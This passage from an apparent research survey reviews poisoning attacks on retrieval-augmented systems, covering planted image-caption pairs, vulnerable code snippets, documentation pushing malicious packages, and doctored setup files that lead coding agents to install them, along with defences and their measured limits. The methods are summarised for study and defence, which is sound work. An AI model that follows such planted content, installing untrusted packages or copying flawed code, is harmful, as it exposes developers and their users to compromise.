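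$$J = a\,J_{\text{match}} + b\,J_{\text{yes}} + c\,J_{\text{sorry}}, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

$J_{\text{match}}$ is the sum of similarities above, $J_{\text{yes}}$ rewards a "Yes" from the reranker, $J_{\text{sorry}}$ rewards the reply "sorry" from the generator, and the weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ balance the goals. On WebQA, one poisoned entry cut accuracy to 0.0% in one set-up, which is the result Ha and colleagues advertise, and to less than 1% in the other set-ups that used the same model as reranker and generator. On MultimodalQA, accuracy fell to between 1.6% and 23%.

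The result also depended on using one model as both reranker and generator. When LLaVA reranked the entries and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the answers, the single entry lowered accuracy on MultimodalQA only from 50% to 47%, or from 51% to 46% if the reranker also used captions. The attack also needs the parameters of every model, and the researchers optimised the image on the same questions they later tested. The result is therefore better evidence of a flaw in the embedding space than of what an outsider could do to a shop's assistant.

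### When the question includes a photograph

*POISONED-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attacks systems in which the user sends a picture with the question, such as a photograph of a building and a request to name it. The retriever compares the whole question, both image and text, with each stored pair.

Like PoisonedRAG, their attack uses one part to get the planted item retrieved and another to produce the attacker's answer. The text of each planted pair begins with a copy of the user's question and continues with a false description, which GPT-4o revises until it produces that answer. The image only has to get the pair retrieved, and the attacker can make it in two ways. In the dirty-label attack, the image is a copy of the user's own photograph, so a picture of the White House may be paired with text about Buckingham Palace. In the clean-label attack, the attacker generates an image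 that matches the false text, then adjusts it until the pair resembles the user's question. This adjustment takes about 400 steps and requires access to the retriever.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues planted five pairs for each of 50 questions in a store of 481,782 pairs called InfoSeek, and did the same in OVEN, a store of 335,135. The system retrieved three pairs per question. Averaged over eight generators, the success rates were:

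| Attack | InfoSeek | OVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Copied photograph | 98% | 94% |
| Drawn and adjusted picture | 90% | 86% |

These rates are close to PoisonedRAG's on text, and the attack achieved them in much larger stores than Ha and colleagues used. Nearly all of this success depended on the image. When the researchers paired PoisonedRAG's texts with matching pictures but did not adjust the pictures to the user's photograph, the retriever fetched these pairs for 5% of the InfoSeek questions and the attack never succeeded.

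Liu, Yuan and colleagues call the copied-photograph version a "no-box" attack, because the attacker knows nothing about the retriever or the generator. But the attacker must know the exact photograph the user will send. An attacker could plausibly know this for a product picture or a famous press photograph, but not for a snapshot somebody takes in front of a building. The study did not test how well the attack works with a different photograph of the same building.

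### Which half carries the lie

In MM-PoisonRAG's local attack, the picture and the caption both contain the false claim, while in the dirty-label attack only the text does. Other researchers disagree about whether falsifying only the image or only the text is enough.

Ha and colleagues tested false captions alone. The retriever never fetched captions paired with blank or unrelated images, because it embeds only images. When the false captions were paired with the correct images, it fetched the pairs for 43% of questions in the set-up without a reranker. Even so, the system gave the false answer to only 4.8% of questions, the same rate as with blank images, so retrieving a false caption with a correct image had no measurable effect on its answers.

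Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, report the opposite. Their attacker can write captions, tags or descriptions but cannot touch the images, as on a shopping site or in a news archive where staff control the photographs. Their retriever scores each pair by its image and its text together:

$$s = w\,(q \cdot v) + (1 - w)\,(q \cdot t)$$

Here $q$, $v$ and $t$ are the embeddings of the question, the image and the text, and $w$ is the weight of the image. Setting $w = 1$ gives the image-only retriever of Ha and colleagues, so a caption can change a record's rank only when $w$ is smaller. Suppose a photograph of the Velden Observatory has a similarity of 0.30 to the question about its dome, its true caption has a similarity of 0.60, and a false caption written to suit the question has a similarity of 0.75. With equal weights, the photograph scores 0.45 with the true caption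 and 0.525 with the false one, so the false pair ranks higher.

The attacker has a language model write several candidate captions that all contain the false claim. The attacker then discards any whose similarity to the image falls below a set limit and picks the remaining one closest to the question. With CLIP as the retriever and BLIP-2 as the generator, one false caption per question cut accuracy on WebQA from 36% to 6%.

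The retriever explains why a caption can promote a record in one system and not in the other, but it does not explain the whole disagreement. On MultimodalQA with CLIP and LLaVA, the two studies had similar results before the generator used the false captions. These captions, paired with truthful images, reached the generator for 43% of questions in one study and 40% in the other, and accuracy before the attack was about 59% in one and 60% in the other. Under attack, accuracy stayed at 60% for Ha and colleagues but fell to 41% for Edemacu and Shokri. The generator evidently gave the caption more weight in Edemacu and Shokri's study. The cause could be the wording of the captions or the way each system presents them to the generator, but neither study separates the two.

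The success rates in *Hidden in the Metadata* also call for caution. The highest, 91.6%, comes from SigLIP, a retriever that found the correct image for only 15% of the MultimodalQA questions before any attack. The scoring is also generous, because an attack counts as successful if the system's answer appears anywhere in the false caption. On WebQA with SigLIP and BLIP-2, the success rate was 25%, although the retriever fetched the false caption for only 11% of questions. At least half of those successes therefore occurred when the false caption wasn't retrieved. The drops in accuracy don't have this problem.

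### A lie in the picture alone

In *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes one edited image per question and controls no text. One model is given a genuine image and plans the smallest edit that would make the wrong answer true. An image editor then makes the edit, and a third model checks that the result supports the wrong answer. For a question about how many toes a rooster has, the edit would change only the foot.

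This attack works against two kinds of retriever. Some systems have a model caption each image and search the captions. The model usually describes the whole scene, such as "a rooster in a farmyard", and does not mention the toes, so the caption is true and matches the question. Other systems embed the image itself, and a small edit barely changes the embedding. Either way, the edited picture ranks where the genuine one would have, and the attacker needs no access to the retriever. The false detail matters once the question directs the generator to it.

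In stores of 30,000 images, the edited picture ranked first for 57% to 88% of the 1,260 questions, depending on the retriever, the captioning model and the store. The complete attack succeeded on 40% to 65% of the questions. Once the generator had the picture, colour changes misled it most often (87% of cases) and changes to the layout of a scene least often (54%).

Even on questions that a generator had answered correctly without any image, the edited picture led it to the attacker's answer 62% of the time on average. The models gave the attacker's answer more often on hard questions than on easy ones (76% versus 63%), which suggests that Ha and colleagues would have measured lower rates if they had kept the questions their models could answer unaided.

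The range of 40% to 65% leaves out some of the attacker's failures, because the experiment used only the 73% of questions for which the editing procedure produced a usable picture at the first attempt. The competing images were also general photographs from two standard collections, so a doctored picture of a blue-chinned sapphire rarely had to outrank a genuine picture of the same species. In a bird archive it would have to, and it might succeed only about half the time because it is almost identical to the original.

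The next table sets the targeted attacks side by side.

| Attack | Where the false claim is | What the retriever embeds | What the attacker must know or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, plain picture | Picture and caption | Image | The question |
| Ha and colleagues, adjusted picture | Picture and caption | Image | The question and the retriever's parameters |
| Liu, Yuan and colleagues, copied photograph | Text | Image and text | The question and the user's photograph |
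| Liu, Yuan and colleagues, adjusted picture | Picture and text | Image and text | The same, and the retriever's parameters |
| Edemacu and Shokri | Caption | Image and caption | The question and the text field |
| Liang, Chen and colleagues | Picture | Image, or a caption the system writes | The question and a genuine picture |

An attacker can thus put the false claim in whichever half of the pair the generator relies on, as long as the half that the retriever embeds still matches the question. In Ha and colleagues' experiment with false captions, the attacker controlled the caption, which affected neither retrieval nor the answer.

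### Medical images

All the attacks in the table assume that the attacker knows the question. Someone attacking a hospital's system would not know which X-ray a doctor will submit next. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, drop that assumption. Their attacker has only a sample of images like those in the store. The retriever compares the doctor's image with the stored images and passes the closest one and its report to the generator.

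The global attack of Ha and colleagues exploits the empty space between questions and photographs, but a new X-ray sits among thousands of similar stored X-rays, so a single planted image at the centre of them all would not work well. The X-ray attack instead sorts the sample into 40 clusters, picks a suitable image for each, and adjusts it towards the cluster's centre. Each planted image is then aimed at scans that resemble its own cluster. In the study's example, this raised the rate at which one planted image appeared among the top five results from 0.01% to 5%.

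The false claims are in the reports. A plainly wrong diagnosis often fails to mislead the generator, which has enough medical knowledge to correct it. GPT-5 therefore rewrites genuine reports on points where doctors might disagree, changing an acute finding to a chronic one, replacing a disease with one that looks similar on the scan, or delaying a follow-up by months.

The attack lowered performance by 8.78% on average across five models and several tasks, with planted records making up less than 1% of the store. The effect varied greatly. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score, GPT-5's score for classifying tissue from bowel cancer fell from 92 to 77 with CLIP as the retriever, but its score on yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays fell only from 94 to 92.

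The average is small mainly because the retriever seldom fetched the planted records. On the tissue images for which it did fetch them, GPT-5 did no better than guessing. The generator received only one record per query in these tests, so it had no genuine report to contradict the planted one. Removing either half of the attack restored much of the performance. This fits the other studies, in which the image gets the record retrieved and the report misleads the generator.

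### Pages stored as pictures

Some systems store each document page as an image instead of extracting its text, which preserves tables, charts and layout. *PoisonedRAG*'s method of copying the question into a passage has no direct equivalent in such a store, but an attacker can adjust the pixels of a page. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) tested this with full access to the models. A single poisoned page ranked first every time with CLIP, in 60% to 80% of cases with the retriever GME, and in 40% to 60% with ColPali, a retriever made for document pages. It ranked in the top five in at least 80% of cases with all three. These rates are all multiples of 20%, so they were probably measured on few targets.

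The study also describes a version in which one page covers a cluster of related questions and leads the generator to give them all the same answer. Liang, Chen and colleagues point out that the main attack needs access to the models' internals. A version without that access prints its message as text on the page, where software that reads text from images could find it.

### Checking whether the halves agree

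The most obvious defence against false pairs is to check whether the text fits the image. Ha and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between each image and its caption, with the threshold set to flag 5% of genuine pairs. The check caught none of the poisoned pairs from their four attacks. A second detector, which looked for odd wording and signs of altered pixels, caught 3% to 10% of them at the same false-alarm rate, about as many as flagging 5% of all pairs at random would catch.

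Checking whether the image and text match fails because the attacker makes both. The picture of the green dome is generated from its caption, so the two match better than many genuine pairs do. Edemacu and Shokri build the check into their attack by discarding captions that fit the image poorly, and the similarity scores of their false captions overlap heavily with those of genuine ones. Yang, Zheng and colleagues found that a consistency filter hardly changed how often the retriever returned their planted scans. The check seems best suited to catching mismatches such as a photograph of the White House with a text about Buckingham Palace, but Liu, Yuan and colleagues did not test it on their attack.

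They tried four other defences. Rewording the user's question lowered the success rate of the adjusted pictures on InfoSeek from 94% to 74% but left the rate for copied photographs at 95%. Deleting duplicate images lowered the rate for copied photographs from 98% to 54% but did not lower it for the adjusted pictures. The duplicate filter compared exact fingerprints of the files, so an attacker could probably evade it by changing one pixel in each copy.

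When the system searched by image and by text separately and merged the results, 65% to 85% of attacks still got through, and accuracy without an attack fell from 95% to 60%. The last defence cleaned every picture with a model that removes hidden changes. On OVEN, this cut the success rate by 66 points for the adjusted pictures but only four for the copied photographs. It also lowered accuracy without an attack from 82% to 70% and took 23 hours on four high-end processors.

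Pictures whose edits look genuine are even harder to filter. Liang, Chen and colleagues ran a forgery detector on 180 of their edited pictures, and it blocked 4%. A fact-checker that read automatically written captions of the same pictures blocked 23%. The caption of a rooster with the wrong number of toes usually doesn't mention toes, so it gives the fact-checker no claim about them to check.

### Giving the generator more pictures

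Retrieving more records weakened PoisonedRAG on text, and it also somewhat weakens image-text poisoning. In 180 cases where the edited picture ranked first, Liang, Chen and colleagues gave the generators either that picture alone or the top three. On average, the generators gave the attacker's answer 70.6% of the time with one picture and 63.1% with three. The drop ranged from 3 to 11 percentage points across models.

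This probably understates what extra pictures can do. The second and third images came from a general photograph collection and rarely showed the same subject, so they could dilute the false picture but not contradict it. A better test would use two genuine photographs of a white dome alongside one doctored photograph of a green one.

IRAG, which Luo, Feng and colleagues presented at the 2026 ACM Web Conference, checks each retrieved image and text against the other and keeps the retrieved records separate, so that a false one has less influence on the answer. According to Liu, Lai and colleagues, it needs several redundant references for every question. A collection with many photographs of the same landmark can supply these, but a shop with one picture of each chair cannot, nor can a hospital that wants to compare a rare finding with its only precedent.

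### Retraining the retriever

DSPrompt goes after the forged similarity itself. It leaves CLIP's own parameters fixed and adds a small number of trainable vectors to each layer, less than 1% of the model's size. Training is a contest between two sides:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(q,\,d^+)} \bigl[\mathcal{L}(\theta;\, q, d^+, \tilde{d})\bigr], \qquad \tilde{d} = \arg\max_{\delta,\,T^-} \; s_\theta\bigl(q, (I_0 + \delta,\, T^-)\bigr)$$

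For each question $q$, a simulated attacker takes an ordinary image $I_0$, adds a small change $\delta$ and a false text $T^-$, and searches for the combination with the highest similarity score $s_\theta$. The defender then adjusts the added vectors $\theta$ so that the genuine record $d^+$ scores higher and the poison $\tilde{d}$ lower. The attacker starts again at every step, which prevents $\theta$ from simply fitting a fixed set of poisoned images. Another term in $\mathcal{L}$ keeps the embeddings of genuine records close to their original CLIP embeddings.

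Liu, Lai and colleagues compared DSPrompt with an undefended system and with RoCLIP, which reranks the results by how well images and captions match. They trained DSPrompt using only the method of PoisonedEye, an attack that moves an image towards the centre of a class of images, so the other two attacks were new to it.

| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | DSPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye, pictures of places | 81% | 26% | 7% |
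| PoisonedEye, pictures of objects | 63% | 32% | 4% |
| Global attack from MM-PoisonRAG | 87% | 38% | 0.6% |
| Adjusted pictures from Poisoned-MRAG | 60% | 58% | 12% |

These are the best results of any defence here, and raising the number of planted pairs from one to ten made no difference in the test on places. The defence had moderate drawbacks. In the test of the global attack, the retrieved records were about 30% less similar to the questions, by CLIP's original measure, than those retrieved without poison. The paper describes the added time per question as negligible, but it reports an increase from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds.

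All three attacks in the table adjust pixels to forge similarity, and DSPrompt learns to undo only that. Other poisoned pictures really do resemble the queries they target, such as the rooster with the wrong number of toes, a copy of the user's own photograph, or a newly drawn green dome. A retriever that ranked these pictures lower would also rank genuine ones lower. Even for adjusted pictures, a harder test would let the attacker redo the adjustments against the finished retriever, which would be possible if the operator published it.

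### Who gains from the second half

Some attacks are harder on images than on text. A false passage that includes a copy of the question succeeds on up to 99% of targets in a text store but has no effect on a retriever that uses only images. There, the attacker has to produce a convincing picture, know the user's photograph or obtain the retriever's parameters. The plain pictures used by Ha and colleagues, which require neither the photograph nor the parameters, succeeded on no more than 46% of questions. But free image generators and editors have made convincing pictures cheap to produce, and Liang, Chen and colleagues made theirs with openly available models on a single consumer graphics card.

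Once an image-text pair is in the retrieval store, having two parts mostly helps the attacker. Small changes to pixels can raise a picture's rank without leaving any odd wording for a reader to notice, and a true caption can get a false picture past a text filter. The pairing helps the defender only if different people supply the picture and the text. In one experiment, a truthful photograph cancelled the false caption because the attacker could not change the photograph. A shop's operator could apply this by photographing the goods itself and letting sellers write only the descriptions, provided that the generator gives the photograph more weight than the text.

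## Malicious code snippets, packages and setup instructions

A coding system imitates the snippets, documentation and project files it retrieves, so a planted snippet can be harmful even if it does exactly what the developer asked for. One example in *CodePoisonRAG* is a Java function that lets users download log files. The safe version checks that the requested file is inside the log folder. The poisoned version replaces that check with a step that only strips spaces from the ends of the file name. Both return the right file for an ordinary request, but the poisoned one also lets a user fetch files from elsewhere on the server, a flaw known as path traversal.

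The attacker needs the code to work, as Lin and colleagues point out, because a developer would throw broken code away and the flaw with it. A false claim about Marovia's currency does harm when somebody believes it. Flawed code does harm when it runs, perhaps months later and to people who never saw it. (False entries in a code knowledge graph work differently, since they mislead an agent about code that already exists.)

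The first attacks on code search tampered with the search model. Wan and colleagues (2022) and Sun and colleagues (2023) poisoned the training data of neural code search engines to create a backdoor. When a query contained a chosen word, the engine ranked code with a hidden marker, such as an altered function name, much higher than it otherwise would. The newer attacks only add material to the store, without changing the models.

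### Vulnerable code from real projects

Lin and colleagues took 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python from ReposVul, a collection of security flaws that programmers had found and fixed in real projects. Each function came in a vulnerable and a repaired version. They built the store from the repaired versions and poisoned it with vulnerable ones. Each query described what a function does, and in the main tests the generator received one retrieved example.

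They tested two kinds of attacker. The first knows the query and plants the vulnerable functions most similar to it, measuring similarity with a different embedding model from the victim's. The second doesn't know the query, so it groups the functions in the store by similarity, picks the most typical ones in each group, and plants the vulnerable function closest to each of these.

The table shows how often the generated code was vulnerable when the attacker knew the query and the system used JINA, a retriever that compares embeddings.

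| Generator | No poison | One planted example | Nine planted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 34% | 37% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 29% | 48% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% | 50% |

With one planted example, JINA retrieved vulnerable code for 38% of queries. If the poison had no effect on the other queries, the increase in CodeLlama's rate for those 38% was

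$$\frac{0.48 - 0.29}{0.38} = 0.50$$

Retrieving a vulnerable example raised the chance of vulnerable output from about 29% to 79%. The attack failed more often at retrieval than at generation, partly because the store always contained a repaired version of the function the developer wanted. In practice, the safe code in a store would rarely match the request so closely, and neither would an attacker's vulnerable code.

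With BM25, a retriever that matches words, one planted example raised CodeLlama's rate only from 27% to 33%. BM25 ranked the right function first for only 14% of queries, compared with 79% for JINA, so the more accurate retriever was also better at finding the planted example.

The BM25 results also show how imprecise the measurements are. With nine planted examples, Llama 3's rate rose by 11 points, but BM25 retrieved vulnerable code for only 7% of queries, so the poison cannot explain the whole rise. Another language model judged whether each program was vulnerable, and when the researchers checked samples by hand, its accuracy ranged from 72% for C++ to 84% for Python. Its errors could produce differences of a few points, but they are less likely to explain the jumps of 16 to 19 points with JINA.

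An attacker who did not know the query had to plant far more code. Planting vulnerable code equal to 20% of the store raised CodeLlama's rate from 29% to 36%. Getting a vulnerable example retrieved for 35% of queries took 9,642 planted functions, whereas an attacker who knew the query achieved a slightly higher retrieval rate with one.

Retrieving three code examples instead of one raised the average rate of vulnerable output from 46% to 49%, whereas retrieving more passages from a text store often reduces the effect of poisoned ones. In this test, the attacker had planted five examples per query, and the vulnerable share of the retrieved code also rose, from 41% to 44%. The result therefore does not show whether several safe examples would offset an unsafe one.

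### Snippets written for one task and one flaw

The attacker in that study could use only flaws in existing code. In *CodePoisonRAG*, from September 2026, the attacker instead takes a safe function for a task that developers are likely to request and rewrites it to contain a chosen weakness. The attacker traces the user's input through the function to a sensitive operation, such as opening a file, removes the protection along that path, and adds a false comment that the code has checked the input.

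The researchers added 85 such snippets, one per task, to a store of 12,053 safe entries. The snippets covered ten types of weakness in Java and C. Each one was among the three examples that the generator received for its task. An attack counted as successful only if the generated code contained the chosen weakness. This happened for 93% of tasks with Code Llama, and for 80% with each of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Qwen 3.5 9B.

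Only Qwen is recent among the three models, and it is small. Code Llama dates from 2023, and the other models that Lin and colleagues tested date from 2024. The results show that the attack still works on a newer small model, but not how the strongest current coding systems would respond.

A control experiment replaced each poisoned snippet with a safe counterpart. Code Llama still wrote the chosen weakness for 25 of the 85 tasks, compared with 79 when the snippets were poisoned. Poisoning therefore accounts for about 64 percentage points of the 93% rate. The effect varied by weakness. For one type of buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, the count rose from none of five to all five. For unsafe deserialisation, in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, it rose only from three of ten to five of ten. The other two generators had no control,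 so their 80% also includes an unknown number of flaws they would have written anyway.

Neither removing the false comments nor rewording the developer's request weakened the attack much. It still succeeded on 77 tasks without the comments, and 78 attacks succeeded with reworded requests. The poison could also affect tasks the attacker had not anticipated. The retriever fetched a poisoned snippet for eight of 50 other programming tasks, and the generated code was vulnerable in six of those eight.

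These rates also depend on the judge. The main judge, GLM-5.1, found the chosen weakness in 80% of Qwen's programs, while a smaller model found it in all of them. Neither *CodePoisonRAG* nor Lin and colleagues ran the generated programs to check that they worked. Both relied on similarity to reference code, and the newer study also used the judge's assessment of whether the code did the requested task.

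### Documentation that recommends a malicious package

An attacker can also make generated code depend on a malicious package, even if the code itself has no flaws. Most programs import packages that other people wrote. Python developers usually get theirs from PyPI, a public index where anyone can upload packages. An attacker can register a package there under a plausible name and then plant documentation that recommends it.

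In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) tested a poisoning attack with Python, Rust and JavaScript. The attacker copies ordinary documentation containing code examples and adds a string of nonsense characters that raises the document's retrieval rank. The attacker also adds a comment beside the import line that recommends the attacker's package as, for instance, safer or more stable.

The attacker does not know what developers will ask, so the first addition targets a set of similar questions. For a document $D$ and the questions $Q_D$ that would normally retrieve it, the attacker looks for the string

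$$\Delta^* = \arg\max_{\Delta} \frac{1}{|Q_D|} \sum_{q \in Q_D} \cos\bigl(E(D \oplus \Delta),\, E(q)\bigr)$$

where $E$ computes an embedding and $D \oplus \Delta$ is the document with the string inserted at the end of one of its lines. For the comment, several language models write suggestions, which the attacker translates into other languages. A small local model then helps to pick the version most likely to make a generator name the package.

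Ye and colleagues counted an attack as successful if an import statement in the generated code named the attacker's package. The table shows some of their results.

| Real package | Change in the fake name | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | Adds "safe" | 68% | 10% | 27% | 26% |
| pandas (Python) | Adds a version number | 36% | 38% | 16% | 23% |
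| requests (Python) | Misspelling | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| scraper (Rust) | Adds a short prefix | 63% | 67% | 65% | 96% |
| uuid (JavaScript) | Adds "safe" | 10% | 1% | 10% | 5% |

Ye and colleagues highlight success rates above 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn, but these are at the upper end of a wide range. Of the six larger models tested, only GPT-4o-mini exceeded 50% for matplotlib. Two exceeded it for seaborn, and only when the fake name contained "malware". The models were better at correcting misspellings than at questioning a correctly spelled name with an extra word. All these models are now old, and some packages had very few test questions.

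For matplotlib, the attack began to work when poisoned documents made up only about 3% of those mentioning the package, or 0.01% of the whole database. It was less reliable when the victim and attacker used different retrievers. For pandas, success on GPT-4o-mini fell from 36% to between 1% and 30%, depending on the victim's retriever. The developer would still have to install the package, and these rates do not include that step.

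### Setup instructions that agents follow

Coding agents can do that last step themselves. When a user asks an agent to set up a project, the agent reads the README file and the list of required packages, then installs the packages. Some packages run code during installation, so installing the wrong one can do harm before anyone uses the program.

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested agents against an attacker who changes only a project's documentation and setup files. They used seven models in four harnesses, the programs that let a model run commands and control what it may do. The request to the agent did not mention security. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided it or warned about it before installing anything.

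Several of the attacks changed where packages came from. A project's files can tell Python's installer, pip, to search another package index in addition to PyPI, and companies often do this for in-house packages. If both indexes offer the same package, pip installs the one with the higher version number. In one test, the extra index supplied an in-house package that the project needed but also offered a malicious copy of a common testing tool, numbered version 99, so an agent that followed the instructions installed both.

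The table shows how often five of the nine combinations of model and harness caught six other attacks.

| Attack | Opus 4.8, Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | Opus 4.8, Copilot CLI | GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 30/30 | 29/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |
| Plausible variant, such as a missing hyphen | 30/30 | 19/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 | 2/30 |
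| Untrusted index on the same computer | 10/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Untrusted index on an outside website | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Extra index hidden in the package list | 10/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Version with a known security flaw | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |

The agents were much better at noticing a wrong name than a wrong source. Bagmar and Saraf suggest this is because training data contains many warnings about misspelled packages, while extra indexes are normal in company projects. Every combination refused to install an unfamiliar package when the suggestion came from an error message, but most followed equally doubtful instructions in a project's files.

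Detection depended on the harness as well as the model. In a larger test of the index on the same computer, Opus 4.8 caught the attack in only 9 of 30 runs with Copilot CLI, compared with all ten with Claude Code. With the outside website, Sonnet 4.6 caught the attack in all ten runs with Copilot CLI and none with Claude Code. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before each command and the second to security instructions in Copilot CLI. But the harnesses also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show which differences are responsible.

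Opus 4.8 in Claude Code named the known flaw in 28 of 30 runs, but only after installing the vulnerable version. The developer could still upgrade, but a warning at that stage would not help with a malicious package that had already run. In another test, Sonnet 4.6 installed a malicious package in all ten runs, then identified it every time the user asked for a security review.

Most of the source attacks used a single example project, repeated ten times, so other projects might give different rates. The pattern was similar for JavaScript and Rust packages. The study did not test how often human developers would make the same mistakes.

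Other researchers have planted similar material in the standing instructions and add-on "skills" that coding agents load. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) and *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) both steer agents towards the attacker's packages this way. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, hid malicious code in the examples in a skill's documentation. Between 12% and 34% of these attacks got past the defences, depending on the setup, while direct malicious instructions never succeeded against the best-defended one.

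### Adding security advice to the prompt

*Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeGuarder, a defence that leaves the poison in place and adds correct advice beside it. The system keeps a second store of past security flaws, their causes and how programmers fixed them. It breaks a request into smaller tasks, retrieves advice for each, and gives the generator the advice for the five riskiest tasks.

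The table gives the average share of secure code across four models, as judged by an automatic detector.

| State of the store | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | 60.8% | 73.1% |
| Five planted examples per query | 50.6% | 66.5% |
| Poison aimed at common functions, queries unknown | 60.1% | 73.2% |

Under the targeted attack, the defended system wrote more secure code than an undefended system did with a clean store. The improvement was 15.9 percentage points (the paper highlights the relative gain, 31.5%). A third of the code was still insecure. The advice also helped where there was no poison, so the gain does not measure how much poison the defence neutralised. Poisoning common functions without knowing the queries had almost no effect in this test, even though the attacker planted vulnerable code equal to about a tenth of the store.

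CodeGuarder's success depended on the type of flaw. With DeepSeek-V3, it prevented 89% of one broad class of memory errors, but only 8% of path traversal flaws and 5% of cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in another user's browser. The system ranks tasks partly by how often each type of flaw appeared in an earlier study of generated code. Memory errors dominate that list, and web flaws such as path traversal receive the minimum weight. These weights cannot fully explain the difference, because SQL injection also receives the minimum weight, and CodeGuarder prevented 36% of those flaws.

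*CodePoisonRAG* provides a harder test, with poison written to produce a particular weakness.

| Generator | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80% | 40% |
| Code Llama 13B | 93% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 80% | 60% |

With Code Llama, the generator still received 84 of the 85 poisoned snippets, so the advice had to counteract a complete working example of the flaw. The advice may have been more relevant than usual, since CodeGuarder's original store and the poisoned snippets both drew on ReposVul.

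Lin and colleagues suggest changing which examples the generator receives, for instance by choosing at random among the closest matches, but they did not test this. It should help most when the attacker has planted a single snippet, because several snippets could make up more of those matches.

### What a program can check

Code is easier to check than prose in some ways, because a program can examine it directly, run it, and look up the packages it uses. Somebody checking a prose claim, such as that Marovia has adopted the florin, has to consult an independent source.

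Static analysis examines code without running it. An analyser can trace a file name from the user's request to the operation that opens the file and report that nothing checks the name on the way. This works best on complete programs. Lin and colleagues used a language model as their judge partly because isolated functions are hard to compile and lack the context that static analysers need. A function that does not check its input is safe if the rest of the program always checks that input first, but a retrieved snippet does not show whether it does.

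Openly malicious behaviour is easier to detect. Static analysis caught 90.7% of the malicious skills that Qu and colleagues created, though 2.5% got past both the analyser and the model's own safeguards. *MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined static analysis with a language model to scan 120,000 GitHub repositories for $338, and found 564 malicious ones that nobody had reported. The system looks for behaviour such as spying and secret cryptocurrency mining. The vulnerable log function does neither, so it would probably pass.

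Ordinary public code also contains many flaws that no attacker planted. In one widely used collection, Lin, Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the Java code that called random-number functions used weak randomness, which can make passwords or access codes predictable. A filter that removed planted flaws of this kind would also remove much of the genuine code.

Static analysis of the generated program does not catch a malicious package either, because the harmful code is in the package. Ye and colleagues ran three standard checkers on programs written from clean and poisoned documentation and found no significant difference in security warnings or code quality. They also asked a language model to look for suspicious material in the documents, the prompt and the finished code, but it caught only some of the attacks.

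An operator can stop many unwanted packages with an allow-list, which permits only approved ones. Ye and colleagues worry that an allow-list would concentrate software on even fewer packages. The list would also block useful new packages until somebody approved them. Attacks tested by Bagmar and Saraf show that the list has to specify more than names, since an untrusted index can offer a malicious package under an approved name. Recording the source and exact fingerprint of each approved version would prevent this substitution.

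Bagmar and Saraf built an automatic check that runs before pip installs anything. It compares package names with those of known packages, flags unknown indexes, including those hidden in package lists, and looks up known security flaws. In a test on eleven attacks it was designed to catch, it caught ten and missed only the suggestion in an error message, which every agent had refused. It wrongly flagged five of the 1,000 most popular Python packages. It does not cover installation methods that leave the package names out of the command.

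Warnings in the prompt were less dependable because each helped only with the problem it named. Telling three Codex models to examine package sources raised their detection of the hidden index from 0% to 93%, but they still installed the vulnerable version every time. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to check versions raised its detection of the vulnerable version from two of ten runs to all ten.

Running new code in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to private files or passwords, limits what a malicious package can do during installation. None of the studies here measured how well a sandbox works on its own. In the closest test, Qu and colleagues removed the protections that an agent's harness provides. One model then executed malicious code 11.3 times as often, while another model's rate hardly changed.

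A sandbox is less useful for finding a planted vulnerability, because the code runs normally until someone sends an input that exploits it. The poisoned log function would pass any test that requests an ordinary log file but fail one that requests a file outside the folder. The operator therefore needs security tests for each kind of flaw as well as functional tests.
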